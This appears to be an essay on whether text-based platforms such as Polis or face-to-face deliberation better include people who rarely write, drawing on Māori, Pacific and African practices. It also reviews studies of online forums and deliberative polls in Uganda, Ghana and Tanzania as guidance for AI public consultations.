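A Māori hui, or gathering, usually takes place on a marae, the ceremonial ground of a kin group in New Zealand. Women call the visitors on, and speakers from both sides then greet one another and the dead. According to Anne Salmond's *Hui* (1975), in some districts all the hosts speak before any visitor does, and in others the two sides alternate. A song follows each speech. Hosts and visitors then press noses and eat together before they discuss the matter at hand, which can go on late into the night. The ceremony that precedes the discussion is an elaborate form of what Young calls greeting.

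Talanoa is a Pacific practice of open conversation, in which people tell stories and build a relationship without a fixed agenda. The Tongan scholar Timote Vaioleti describes it in *Talanoa Research Methodology* (2006) as almost always face to face. Silence is also part of communication in the region, and Unaisi Nabobo-Baba's *Knowing and Learning* (2006) explains how it can express respect among indigenous Fijians. When Fiji led the UN climate talks, the Talanoa Dialogue of 2018 took written submissions through a website and also held meetings where delegates told stories.

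The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described a third example in *Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics* (1995). Among the Ashanti of Ghana, each lineage chose a head, and the heads sat on a council with the chief. They talked until they reached a consensus instead of voting. A minority could still think the majority was wrong but agree on what to do, because the others had taken its objections into account. In his view, a vote denies the losing side this influence on the decision.

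A platform that collects separate votes removes most of what these meetings depend on. A weighted lottery decides the order of the cards. Nobody knows who wrote them, so an elder's experience and a speaker's reputation carry no weight. Polis offers only "agree", "disagree" and "pass", so someone who stays silent out of respect and someone who doesn't understand the sentence both count as passing. People can also leave when they like. The "consensus" that the software then calculates is an overlap between opinions people already held. It isn't consensus in Wiredu's sense, because no one has had to accommodate anyone else.

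But the text box also removes some differences in rank. Women don't make formal speeches on most marae, though some tribes allow it. In 1998 the Māori activist Titewhai Harawira protested when Helen Clark, then leader of New Zealand's opposition, was allowed to speak on the marae at Waitangi while Māori women were not. In Fiji, commoners and younger people often keep quiet in front of chiefs, so their silence isn't necessarily consent. Wiredu himself listed seniority in age among the qualifications for a lineage head. The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze, in *Democracy or Consensus?*, replied that Wiredu gave too much credit to persuasion, because the authority of chiefs and elders also rested on belief in the ancestors. India's village assemblies are unequal too. A young woman who has to defer to her elders in a meeting can vote against them on Polis without anyone knowing, and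 her vote counts as much as theirs.

### Writing or the text box?

Oral cultures also differ from one another, and so do written ones. Even within a single country, the hui has two speaking orders. Some Vai used their script to keep diaries and record traditional tales, and one Muslim association had a constitution written in it. Writing can be used for greetings, stories or by-laws, but a Polis card is poorly suited to greetings and stories because it is short, allows no reply and asks for a yes or a no.

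A longer text box would solve part of the problem, though it would mean more work for people who find writing hard. Stories also expose the people who tell them. Someone who has to describe a humiliating experience to be heard carries a burden that other participants don't, and writing anonymously eases that burden in a way that a meeting cannot.

Deliberative theorists have largely accepted Young's criticism. Chambers, who works in this tradition herself, says Young exposed a blind spot and changed the theory dramatically. Bächtiger and Beste now call the version centred on rational argument "old" deliberation, and researchers who score debates with the Discourse Quality Index count storytelling as a form of justification. Wu would admit rhetoric and stories at several stages of a decision, provided they meet minimum standards. An AI developer could follow that advice by collecting experiences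 first, drafting rules from them, and putting the rules to a vote with the stories attached.

In *Inclusion, Equality and Bias in Designing Online Mass Deliberative Platforms*, Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2021) reviewed 84 papers and found that platforms tend to nudge people towards preferred forms of argument, using simple definitions of good and bad arguments that suit an algorithm. Sixteen of the papers were about tools for structuring arguments and four were about human facilitators. Designers were also unlikely to notice if the format put some people off. Of 64 design studies, 19 did not describe the test users, and where researchers reported the users' education, it was nearly always at university level.

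One reason for the short card was that software in 2021 could count votes on a thousand sentences far more easily than it could analyse a thousand stories. Anthropic's interviews suggest that developers can now collect and process very large numbers of long answers, so this reason for asking people to turn an experience into a rule is much weaker.

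## Among people who are online, does text make participation more equal?

A written discussion has no loud voices or interruptions, and people can join it after the children are in bed, so developers could reasonably hope that text makes participation more equal. Researchers can measure how evenly individuals contribute or how evenly groups, such as women and men, do. Studies of text often find very large gaps between individuals but small gaps between groups, so text can look fair or unfair depending on which gap a researcher measures.

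### The case for text

People who write have more time to think than people who speak. Price (2009), in *Citizens Deliberating Online*, argues that putting half-formed ideas into words helps people work out what they believe, and that they can reread and edit a message before posting it. People seem to use the extra time. Davies and Chandler describe three online discussions that the Dutch town of Hoogeveen started in 2001 and 2002. Posts averaged 179 words on the forum, where people could write whenever they liked, and 30 and 46 words in the two live chats.

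Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* that interruption is one of the main ways people in a room shut others out, but that nobody can interrupt a chat message, because it appears only once its writer has finished it.

Anonymity may make people bolder. Davies and Chandler report that South Korean voters in an experiment participated more actively when they could post anonymously. After a company ended anonymous posting on its staff forum, employees wrote fewer and shorter posts. But some studies found that anonymous participants were more likely to turn up late or make trouble.

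A forum also suits people who cannot attend meetings at a set time. Davies, O'Connor and colleagues (2009), in *An Online Environment for Democratic Deliberation*, went to public meetings in East Palo Alto, a low-income city in California, before they designed a forum called Deme. Many residents worked double shifts, had long commutes or had families to look after. Many people believed that a handful of well-connected people who sat on several committees made the decisions. A forum lets people contribute without attending, and gives those who missed a meeting a record of what happened. These observations were an argument for building Deme and did not test whether it made participation more equal. Spanish speakers with little English, about 40% of residents, were also especially likely to lack the skills to use the internet, which limits who a forum could reach.

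Only people who read well get the last advantage. They prefer reading to listening and take in more per minute that way, according to research that Davies and Chandler review. Most people also prefer speaking to writing and get more done by speaking, probably because it takes less mental effort. A fluent reader would therefore do best by reading other people's views and answering aloud. Forum users have to write their answers, so fluent readers benefit only from the reading, and weak readers don't benefit from either.

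Among written formats, an anonymous forum can have all the advantages in the table below, while live chat and Polis each lack at least one.

| Advantage | Live text chat | Forum open for days | Polis cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to think and edit | Little | Yes | Yes |
| No interruption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity | If organisers choose it | If organisers choose it | Yes, other participants see no names |
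| Suits carers and shift workers | No, it has a fixed hour | Yes | Yes |
| Participants can answer one another | Yes | Yes, slowly | No |

### The Community Forum trial

The largest controlled comparison of online and face-to-face deliberation took place in the United States between August and November 2012. A federal health agency commissioned it as part of its Community Forum project, and the American Institutes for Research ran it. Participants discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the evidence, or whether society should ever set limits.

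The organisers recruited 1,774 people in and around Chicago, Sacramento, Durham in North Carolina and Silver Spring in Maryland. Participants had to speak English and have internet access. The organisers randomly assigned them to one of four discussion methods or to a group that only read the briefing materials.

| Method | People | What they did | Facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief citizens' deliberation | 309 | One two-hour meeting | Active |
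| Community deliberation | 292 | Two meetings of two and a half hours, a week apart, with a text forum in between | Active in the meetings |
| Online deliberative poll | 262 | Four 75-minute voice discussions online | Minimal, by students |
| Citizens' panel | 98 | Two and a half days of meetings | Three active facilitators per group |
| Reading only | 377 | Read the materials | None |

(The numbers add up to 1,338, so the other 436 recruits presumably dropped out.)

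*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (Showers, Tindall and Davies, 2015) counts how many words each person contributed, using transcripts and forum archives. The useful comparison for text is within community deliberation, where the same people met in person and could also use a forum that ran on a version of Deme.

### Measuring inequality with the Gini index

Showers and colleagues summarised each session with a Gini index, which is 0 when everyone contributes the same amount and 1 when one person contributes everything. Their formula is:

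G = (N + 1)/(N − 1) − 2 × S / (N × (N − 1) × m)

N is the number of people and m is the average number of words per person. S is the sum, over all people, of each person's word count times their rank, where ranks run from 1 for the most talkative person to N for the least.

Suppose four people contribute 400, 300, 200 and 100 words, an average of 250. S is 400 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 200 × 3 + 100 × 4, or 2,000. The first part of the formula is 5/3, or 1.67, and the second is 2 × 2,000 / (4 × 3 × 250), or 1.33. The Gini index is therefore 0.33.

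If they instead contribute 900, 100, 0 and 0 words, the average is still 250, but S falls to 1,100, the second part falls to 0.73, and the index rises to 0.93.

If you pick two people from a group at random, the expected difference between their contributions is twice the Gini index times the group's average. In the first example, that is 2 × 0.33 × 250, or about 167 words.

People who contribute nothing raise the index a great deal. If four silent people join the group that contributed 400, 300, 200 and 100 words, the index rises from 0.33 to 0.71, although the original four write as much as before. A high figure for a forum can therefore mean that a few people wrote most of the posts, that many people never posted, or both.

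### What the trial found about individuals

| Setting | Words | Number of contributions | Average length of a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief citizens' deliberation | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Community deliberation, face to face | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Citizens' panel | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Online voice discussion | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Text forum, everyone | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Text forum, posters only | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
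| The same posters, face to face | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The text forum was by far the least equal setting. Its inequality index for words was 0.70, compared with 0.37 when the same groups met in a room. Much of the difference came from people who never posted. Among those who did post, the index was 0.47. In a group of twelve, about the average size, the two forum figures imply that roughly five people wrote nothing.

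Even among those who posted, participation was less equal in the forum than in the room (0.47 against 0.35). The number of posts per person was about as even as the number of speaking turns, but some people wrote much longer posts than others. In a meeting, a facilitator and a time limit discourage long speeches, but a forum usually has neither. A character limit like the one on Polis would remove most of this difference, but it would also prevent the longer explanations and stories that some people need.

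Supporters of text often hope that quiet people will write what they would not say. The trial gives little sign of this. People who posted on the forum also contributed more in the meetings, with an average of 10% of the words, compared with 8.5% for those who did not post. They spoke more often but more briefly. Some shy people may well have posted, but overall the forum gave extra space to people who were already taking more than their share. (One of the two meetings came after the forum, so posting may also have made people more willing to speak.)

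Showers and colleagues conclude that the online voice discussions were "on par" with meetings in a room, which is a little generous. The online discussions' inequality index of 0.44 matches the citizens' panel but is significantly higher than for the other two face-to-face methods. The panel also had about 24 people in a session, compared with nine or ten online, and larger groups were less equal in two of the three face-to-face methods. Small groups talking online were therefore about as unequal as much larger groups in a room, possibly because the online groups had the least facilitation.

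### Women and men, race and schooling

The differences between groups were much smaller in the trial. Showers and colleagues measured them with correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

Women contributed about as much as men in most settings, except in the brief citizens' deliberation, where being a woman had a correlation of −0.15 with a person's share of the words. Among people who posted on the forum, women spoke less than men in the meetings (−0.14), but the gap on the forum was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.08). Showers and colleagues treat this as evidence that a forum is more equal between women and men than a meeting is. The evidence is weak because two correlations this close could easily differ by chance. The two meetings also supplied more observations than the forum, so a small gap there was more likely to be statistically significant.

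The results on race are less favourable to online formats. White people who posted on the forum wrote more than other posters (0.19), although the same people showed no clear racial gap in the meetings. In the online voice discussions, white participants also contributed more and Black participants less. Both online gaps shrank but remained when the researchers allowed for age and education. Text cannot fully explain the gaps, since one of the two settings used speech. Showers and colleagues suggest that weaker facilitation may explain them, and call for more research.

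Black participants rated all but one of the methods as more equal than white participants did, even where they had contributed fewer words. An organiser who only asked people whether the discussion felt equal would have missed the difference in how much each group contributed.

People with more education contributed slightly more, both on the forum (correlation 0.18) and in the same groups' meetings (0.14). Both correlations are weak, and education accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how much people wrote on the forum. The forum therefore seems to have widened the participation gap between more and less educated people only slightly, if at all, which surprised the researchers.

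That result provides little evidence about people who find writing hard. The organisers matched their groups to the local population on gender, age and ethnicity, but not on education. On a scale from 1 (did not finish high school) to 8 (studied beyond a four-year degree), the average in the community deliberation groups was 5.65. The sample included too few early school leavers to show how much such people would write. The trial also excluded everyone who was offline, so it did not test whether requiring internet access changes who takes part.

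The forum was a poor test of written deliberation in other ways too. Posting was optional, and the organisers intended the forum more for questions and personal anecdotes about the topic than for debate. Participants had already met one another, which would weaken any benefit from anonymity. No group used only a forum, as Showers and colleagues acknowledge, so the trial never randomly assigned people to text or speech alone. The figure of 0.70 therefore applies to an optional forum added to a meeting. It is relevant to the many online consultations that are also optional, but participation might be far more equal in a forum that people had to use.

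### Live text with a moderator

Kennedy and colleagues studied 1,609 participants in 275 live text discussions on a platform called Common Ground for Action, where people were expected to write. In each session, 5 to 12 people discussed a policy topic, such as immigration or the opioid crisis, and a trained moderator encouraged everyone to contribute. Participants usually appeared under their first names, with randomly assigned avatars.

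Women posted 8% fewer comments than men, but their comments were longer, so the two groups' total word counts did not differ significantly. Non-white participants wrote about 17% fewer words than white participants, a gap of around 50 words in a session where the average person wrote 300. People over 65 wrote about 24% fewer words than people under 30.

The gender result fits the idea that text helps by preventing interruptions, although there was no face-to-face group for comparison. Women and men contributed more equally when the moderator had a recognisably female name, but only because men wrote less.

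The racial gap is harder to explain. Every session had an active moderator, so poor facilitation cannot be the reason. Participants could not see one another, but text hides some characteristics better than others. When Kennedy and colleagues trained a program to guess people's characteristics from their words alone, it was right about gender 66% of the time, barely better than the 64% it would have scored by always guessing "female". It was right about race 68% of the time, against 56% for always guessing "white". Other participants may have picked up similar clues. Some people may also have written less for reasons unrelated to how others saw them, such as less interest in the topic or less confidence that their view was wanted.

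The study was observational, so these groups may have differed in other ways. About three quarters of the participants were under 30, and many were university students. Kennedy and colleagues did not compare people by education. Their finding that women and men fare about equally in text therefore comes mostly from young people who write regularly, and it may not hold for people who rarely write.

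Price reports on two earlier experiments at the University of Pennsylvania that drew on a much broader sample. The first put American adults into 60 groups that met about once a month during the 2000 presidential campaign. The second held four rounds of discussion on health care in 2004 and 2005. Participants came from a survey panel whose members had been chosen by random telephone dialling and given free equipment for going online through a television. This removed the cost of a device and a connection, but the first experiment's sample still underrepresented non-white people and people who had not finished high school.

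Only 30% to 40% of those invited attended a typical written discussion about politics. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to be white than those who stayed away. The best predictor of attendance was how many reasons people could already give for their own opinion and for the opposite one.

Price found that those who attended contributed fairly evenly. Women wrote more than men in the first experiment and about the same amount in the second. People whose opinions were furthest from the rest of their group wrote at least as much as others, which suggests they didn't feel pressure to keep quiet. But people with more education and political knowledge wrote more, and older people wrote less. Better typists also wrote more, but the effect was not large, though some weak typists may never have attended.

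Price thinks these biases are small compared with those in the literature on face-to-face groups. Davies and Chandler go further and contrast the findings with spoken discussion "in a controlled setting". But neither experiment had a face-to-face group. The control groups only answered surveys, so the experiments cannot show that text caused the equality.

An experiment by Tucey (2010), which Davies and Chandler also review, did include all three formats. Participants discussed global warming and stem cell research face to face, in a live text chat, or on a forum that stayed open for 24 hours. Participation was most equal on the forum and least equal face to face. The Community Forum found the opposite, probably because its forum was an optional extra, while Tucey's was the main task. But people on Tucey's forum mostly stated and repeated their positions instead of answering one another,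 and the face-to-face discussions were of higher quality. The Gini index doesn't measure whether people respond to one another, and it is 0 whenever everyone writes the same amount.

### Forums that people can ignore

Payment doesn't guarantee equal participation either. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019) describes a three-week forum on Singapore's population policy. Participants received 50 Singapore dollars for taking part and up to 30 more for activity such as reading, liking and replying to posts. They were anonymous, identified only by number, and had flexible hours.

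More than 1,200 people received invitations and 510 logged in at least once. They wrote 6,508 posts, or about 13 each, with a standard deviation of 36, which means that most people wrote little and a few wrote a great deal. The most active person wrote at least 305 posts, nearly 5% of the total. Liking posts was easier than writing them, and the average participant liked 42. The forum had also lost many people with less schooling before it began. The initial survey sample was representative of the country on education, but 58% of those who logged in had a university degree, compared with 31% of the population.

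In November 2002, Hamburg held a four-week online debate about the city's plans for growth. Lührs, Albrecht and colleagues (2004) describe in *Online Diskurse als Instrument politischer Partizipation* how each new post moved its thread to the top of the first page, where it stayed only if other people kept replying. People who posted often therefore had more influence over what everyone else saw first. Lührs and colleagues conceded that participation could not be fully equal, because some people lacked internet access or the skills for a written discussion on a computer.

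*Whose Voice Is Heard in Online Deliberation?* (Albrecht, 2006) examined who took part in an online debate. A few very active users dominated the discussion, and Albrecht concluded that education and income still influence who is willing to take part online. Albrecht also judged the quality of the debate to be close to deliberative theory's ideal of rational argument. By Young's standards, that is only partly a good thing, because people with a lot of schooling have had the most practice at that kind of argument.

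Facilitators can draw more people in, depending on what they do. Davies and Chandler describe an online discussion about the future of the World Trade Center site in New York, in which some groups had professional facilitators who actively guided and summarised the debate. Women and non-white residents, who had been less likely to register, seemed to participate more in those groups than in groups with basic facilitation. In Singapore, by contrast, participants rated the discussion lower when moderators did more. Those moderators welcomed people, dealt with inappropriate posts and drew a daily map of the contributions they thought best, which is a different task from encouraging quiet people to write.

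### Equal groups, unequal individuals

Most of these results are consistent with each other once we distinguish the two kinds of equality. In each of the two invented discussions below, four women and four men write 2,000 words in total.

| | Words by each woman | Words by each man | Gap between women and men | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion A | 900, 100, 0, 0 | 900, 100, 0, 0 | None | 0.80 |
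| Discussion B | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 300, 300, 300, 300 | Women write a third less | 0.11 |

Discussion A is more equal when comparing women with men, while discussion B is more equal when comparing individuals. Optional forums tend to resemble discussion A. The Community Forum's posters showed no significant gender gap, but the forum as a whole had an index of 0.70. Moderated live chats are closer to discussion B. Most people write something, but non-white and older participants write less.

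Equality between groups is not enough if the aim is to learn what people value. In discussion A, women contribute half the words, but one woman writes 90% of that half. Her views may differ from those of the two women who write nothing, and she may have more in common with the man who writes 900 words than with them. This is a real concern because the people who wrote most in the text-chat experiments also tended to know more about politics.

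Equality between individuals is a limited goal, because people may have good reasons to contribute different amounts. Someone who reads a forum, finds their view already there and clicks "like" has taken part, although they add nothing to a word count. Requiring them to write 200 words would lower the Gini index without adding anything new to the discussion.

Polis deals with this by separating voting from writing. Nobody gains extra influence by voting on the same statement twice, so a prolific writer cannot outvote anyone. But in Gelauff's conversations, 15.8% of participants submitted a statement. Even if they had all written the same number, the Gini index for writing would be about 0.84, and any differences among them would push it higher. Writing was therefore more unequal than participation in the Community Forum's text forum, although writing a single sentence takes much less effort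 than joining a debate.

A platform can even out contributions by giving everyone a set task. In OpenAI's ranking study, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, so no one could review more than four times as many as anyone else. But writing new criteria was optional, and it was the only part of the task in which people could raise something OpenAI had not thought of.

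## Can people who cannot read deliberate well in person?

Everyone who wrote in those online discussions could read, so the studies cannot show how people who can't read would manage in a discussion that didn't require reading. Some scholars doubted that ordinary people could deliberate at all. The political theorist Russell Hardin expected deliberation to work, if anywhere, in parlours and small academic gatherings. Since 2014, researchers in several African countries have tested these doubts by replacing the written parts of a consultation with speech and film.

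### Two districts in Uganda

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, briefs them, has them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, introduced the method in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® in the Bududa and Butaleja Districts of Uganda*, the first deliberative polls in Africa took place in July 2014.

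*Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes polls in two districts of about 200,000 people each. Most families there live by subsistence farming, and frequent floods and rock slides force some to move. A team from Makerere University in Kampala ran the polls, with help from Stanford and money from USAID, the American aid agency. An advisory group of academics, officials and charities drew up 36 proposals on resettlement, land management and population pressure. Participants rated the importance of each proposal from 0 to 10, before and after the discussions.

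| Step | How the team avoided reading and writing |
|---|---|
| Invitation | Interviewers visited randomly chosen households and picked one person at random in each |
| First survey | An individual interview of 35 to 40 minutes |
| Briefing | A video |
| Discussion | Two days of talk in small groups with trained moderators |
| Final survey | A second individual interview |

Oral surveys keep a participant's answers private from neighbours but not from the interviewer, so some people may give the answer they think a visitor from a university wants to hear.

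About nine in ten of the people approached in Uganda took part on both days. In Bududa the team interviewed 210 people and 11 others refused. Of those interviewed, 201 completed both days, a response rate of 91%. In Butaleja 217 of the 232 people interviewed completed both days, and the response rate was 89%. Fewer than half of the people invited to Price's written discussions attended a typical session, although those discussions continued for months. The Ugandan team had the support of local leaders and a topic that mattered to people, and it paid participants' transport costs and about seven dollars a day each. The daily payments for 418 people over two days come to about $5,900, not including transport, staff or the interviews.

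About two thirds of the participants had only primary schooling or none (68% in Bududa and 65% in Butaleja). One in ten in Bududa, and slightly fewer in Butaleja, had never been to school. Fishkin and colleagues report schooling but not reading ability, and people with a few years of primary school may or may not be able to follow a written page. The polls are therefore good evidence about people with little education, but less direct evidence about people who cannot read.

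Men were over-represented, at 59% of participants in Bududa and 66% in Butaleja. Interviewers chose at random from a list of household members, but the first person they met supplied the list. Any women that person left out could not be selected and don't appear among the refusals. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the discussions still served women's interests, since sending girls to school as well as boys came first among the final priorities in Bududa and second in Butaleja. That is weak evidence that women were heard, because at least 96% of participants in each district already rated the proposal as important before the discussions.

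### Sirens instead of text messages

In each district, 11 of the 36 ratings changed significantly. The table shows five changes from Butaleja, measured by the share of participants who rated each proposal above 5.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send disaster warnings by text message | 60% | 42% |
| Sound disaster warnings by siren | 79% | 92% |
| Ban settlement in high-risk areas | 46% | 67% |
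| Have communities maintain water channels in the wet season | 78% | 67% |
| Have communities clear silt from riverbeds | 55% | 42% |

Fishkin and colleagues guess, sensibly, that people turned against text warnings because they could not rely on having a charged phone or a signal. Another possible reason, which they don't mention, is that text warnings have to be read. An organiser who had consulted Butaleja by text would have heard mainly from the people best able to receive text messages.

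The fall in support for clearing silt also suggests that people weighed practical reasons. As they talked, they realised how much machinery and labour the work would take. In Bududa, support for the same proposal rose from 52% to 64%. Participants in the two districts answered the same questions and reached different conclusions, which is hard to explain if people with little schooling agree with whatever the organisers put to them.

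Participants also disagreed with their local officials, who had been merging clinics and schools into fewer, better ones. People in Bududa put small village clinics and one-room schools among their top three priorities. They said many children lived too far away to walk to school, and that parents kept girls at home for fear of sexual assault on the way. The officials had also weighed quality against distance, but they did not have to walk to the schools themselves. Fishkin and colleagues say the officials were receptive.

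Another worry was that people with little education would follow their group's majority to a more extreme position. Researchers had found this in group discussions in Colorado, in 80% of cases in one city and 93% in another. In Uganda, it happened in 54% of cases in Bududa and 51% in Butaleja, about as often as the opposite.

### Did the educated members sway the rest?

In a mixed group, people who have never been to school may defer to the few who have been to secondary school. Fishkin and colleagues tested for this by checking, for each group and each proposal, whether the group's average had moved towards the starting position of its more educated members. This gave 504 cases in Bududa (14 groups times 36 proposals) and 540 in Butaleja.

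Suppose four educated members of a group rate sirens at 9 on average, and ten others rate them at 6.5. The group's average is 7.2. A rise to 7.8 after the discussion would be a move towards the educated members' view, and a fall to 6.9 would be a move away from it. If educated members regularly imposed their views, groups would move towards those views in nearly all cases.

Groups moved towards the more educated members' starting view only 24% of the time in Bududa and 42% in Butaleja. They moved towards the men's view 21% and 25% of the time, and towards the older participants' view 47% and 53%. This is strong evidence against the fear that educated people or men would get their way on everything.

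A move away from the educated members' view does not show that less educated people prevailed. A group's average always lies between the averages of its two parts, so any move away from one part's view is a move toward the other's. In Bududa, all the ratings that changed significantly went up. If less educated people had started with higher ratings on most proposals, a general rise would count as a move toward their view, even if no member had persuaded another.

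The test also counts a tiny shift the same as a large one, so educated members could have lost slightly on many proposals but prevailed on the few that mattered. It does not measure who spoke, for how long, or whether anyone listened. It cannot detect influence over the agenda either, because the advisory group settled the 36 proposals before participants arrived. Fishkin invented the method and holds the trademark on it, so evidence from other teams is especially useful.

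Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys (2020), in *Three Facets of Political Inequality*, provide some from Kampala. They studied 188 small meetings about a charter of services that the city authority was planning. One topic was whether the city should put more services online or improve its face-to-face offices, which they expected to divide people by education. They describe what a person gets out of a decision with a simple equation:

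w = k + π × a

Here a is what a person does, such as turning up and speaking, and π is how much difference each act makes to them. k is what they would have got anyway, and w is the total. If two people want shorter queues, and one argues for them while the other says nothing, they differ in a, but both may get what they want.

In the Kampala meetings, men took part much more than women, and native Luganda speakers more than others, so the spoken format still had a language barrier. There was some evidence that officials responded more to men and to Luganda speakers, and the discussion leaders' own views had a strong influence. Yet Bosancianu and colleagues found little sign that the final decisions matched some citizens' preferences better than others'.

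A test that measures only changes in opinion, like the one in Bududa and Butaleja, could therefore give a reassuring result for a meeting in which women hardly spoke. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants only ratings of a fixed list. It is a bigger problem for one who also wants new ideas and reasons, because those come only from the people who speak.

### Ghana and Senegal

*Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-day poll on sanitation and food in Tamale, the largest city in northern Ghana, in January 2015. The team interviewed 243 people, and 208 completed both days. Each day opened with a 15-minute video, the surveys were oral, and graduate students who knew the local language moderated the groups.

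One question was whether vegetables should be grown only with clean water. Many people in Tamale used untreated waste water, which spread disease, but insisting on clean water would mean less food. On a scale where 10 meant using only clean water, the average rose from 9.04 to 9.53. One participant conceded that a ban on waste water would put people out of work, but argued that the city would otherwise spend the money for clean water on treating the sick. This fits the definition of deliberation well because the speaker states the best reason against a view and then answers it.

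Participants learned a modest amount. The share of correct answers to five factual questions rose from 25% to 38%, and the share of participants who could identify malaria as the country's leading cause of death rose from 31% to 47%.

Ratings of 28 of the 40 proposals changed significantly, but the poll was an easier test than this suggests. As Chirawurah and colleagues acknowledge, the advisory group had picked sensible proposals, so there were often few good arguments against them, and every proposal scored well both before and after. The poll also had no control group. The only proposal whose rating fell was a mobile phone service giving information to farmers. The fall was negligible, and people still gave it 7.65 out of 10, but it finished 39th out of 40, so they clearly had more urgent needs.

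Groups in Tamale moved towards the more educated members' starting view 54% of the time, and towards men's views 43% of the time. The figure for education varied widely by topic. It was 83% for partnerships with private companies to turn waste into energy and 75% for sewage treatment plants, but only 33% for banning the use of waste water in gardens, a practice people knew from experience.

Educated people may carry more weight when the subject is technical, which would matter for discussions of AI. But the 83% figure appears to represent ten groups out of twelve, and across 19 topics, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

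The poll in Senegal adds little evidence. Fishkin and colleagues mention high participation there but give no figures. The poll took place in Tivaouane Peul, near Dakar. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the government wanted advice on allocating resources as the area urbanised.

### A national experiment in Tanzania

The strongest evidence comes from Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas worth about fifteen times its annual GDP. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) asked what the country should do with the money. Tanzanian policymakers had told them privately that subsistence farmers could not deliberate meaningfully about such a complex subject. For AI developers, gas policy is a closer parallel than floods or toilets, because most people had no experience of it and depended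 on the organisers for information.

The team interviewed 2,001 adults across the country. It showed a half-hour video on the options to 702 of them, chosen at random, and invited 401 of those, also chosen at random, to two days of discussion in Dar es Salaam in April 2015. The organisers paid for travel and accommodation, and 370 people came. Everyone in the study received a free mobile phone, and interviewers reached 93% of the original sample by phone for the final survey.

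The table shows how far each group differed from people who received neither the video nor the discussion, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying cash to households | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People learned from the video, but it did not change their opinions. The two days of discussion changed opinions on exports and cash payments, but not on saving, which most people opposed throughout. The event also included sessions with experts, so talk among participants may not explain the whole effect. Still, a developer who asks for people's views after sending them only a short explainer would probably not get the views those people would hold after a discussion.

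People who knew little about politics and current events changed their opinions about as much as people who knew a lot. Poorer and richer participants also mostly changed their opinions by similar amounts, although richer participants changed theirs less on cash payments, which they had liked less to begin with.

The team also had a better test of whether educated people dominated. It assigned participants to groups of about fifteen at random, so by luck some groups had educated members who favoured exports and others had educated members who didn't. If educated people sway a discussion, members of the first kind of group should end up keener on exports than members of the second. The researchers estimated this with the equation:

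final opinion = γ₀ + γ₁ × own first opinion + γ₂ × average first opinion of the educated members of the group + error

The test is whether γ₂ differs from zero, the value it would have if educated members had no special influence. A general rise in support, which could distort the test in Bududa, cannot distort this one because it affects every group equally and is included in γ₀.

Across four topics, the estimates of γ₂ ranged from −0.22 to 0.07, and none was significantly different from zero. The results for men and for richer people were similar, and facilitators' own views had no significant effect. But the estimates are imprecise. For cash payments, γ₂ was 0.07 with a margin of error of about 0.24, so the data rule out strong domination but not a moderate influence.

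Fishkin also co-wrote this paper, but Sandefur and colleagues registered their main outcomes before the event and published their data, so other researchers can check the results.

They later put some of the same questions to 124 officials, academics and other members of the Tanzanian elite. The elite's answers differed significantly from the public's on five of eight questions. For example, the elite was keener to save the money and less keen on international oversight, which some of them would have been subject to. Asking well-educated people to speak for everyone else would have produced different advice.

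### A jury with a film, a painting and a play

A two-day citizens' jury in Kampala considered a question closer to AI, whether researchers should be able to use patients' electronic medical records. *Adapting citizens' jury methodology for use in Uganda* (Waitt, Nakyeyune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers combined expert witnesses with art. A Ugandan film team made summaries, a local artist painted the themes as they emerged, and a drama group of people living with HIV performed an interactive sketch of the main points.

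The painting gave jurors a record of the discussion that they could follow without reading, whereas most assemblies use written notes. The play let people with a great deal to lose from a leak of medical data present the issue in a form close to what Young meant by storytelling, without each having to give a personal confession. But film-makers, painters and actors choose what to emphasise, so their work can mislead. A written briefing can too, but organisers can check a page for balance more easily than a performance.

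The jurors agreed unanimously that researchers could use the data, provided there was appropriate consent and data protection. Waitt and colleagues think the method would work in similar settings. The verdict shows that a jury can reach a conditional judgement about data this way, but its unanimity is hard to interpret because jurors with doubts may go along with the others. Deliberative polls avoid this problem because organisers interview participants separately and never require a verdict. An organiser could easily combine the two, using films and plays for the briefing and private interviews at the end.

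### Local hosts and village raffles

In-person meetings work well within a district or a city, but a global assembly would have to fly people in, which few organisers can afford. As a compromise, the Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people from around the world by video call to discuss the climate crisis. Local organisations acted as hosts and supplied an internet connection and interpretation where participants needed them.

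With this arrangement, a person can take part in an online assembly without owning a computer or speaking the assembly's working language. It also makes them dependent on the host. If the host shortens a story to its main point while interpreting, the other members hear only the main point, and the speaker may never find out. Organisers therefore need to train and check the hosts as carefully as they check the technology. The assembly was about climate, not AI, but it is a model for AI consultations.

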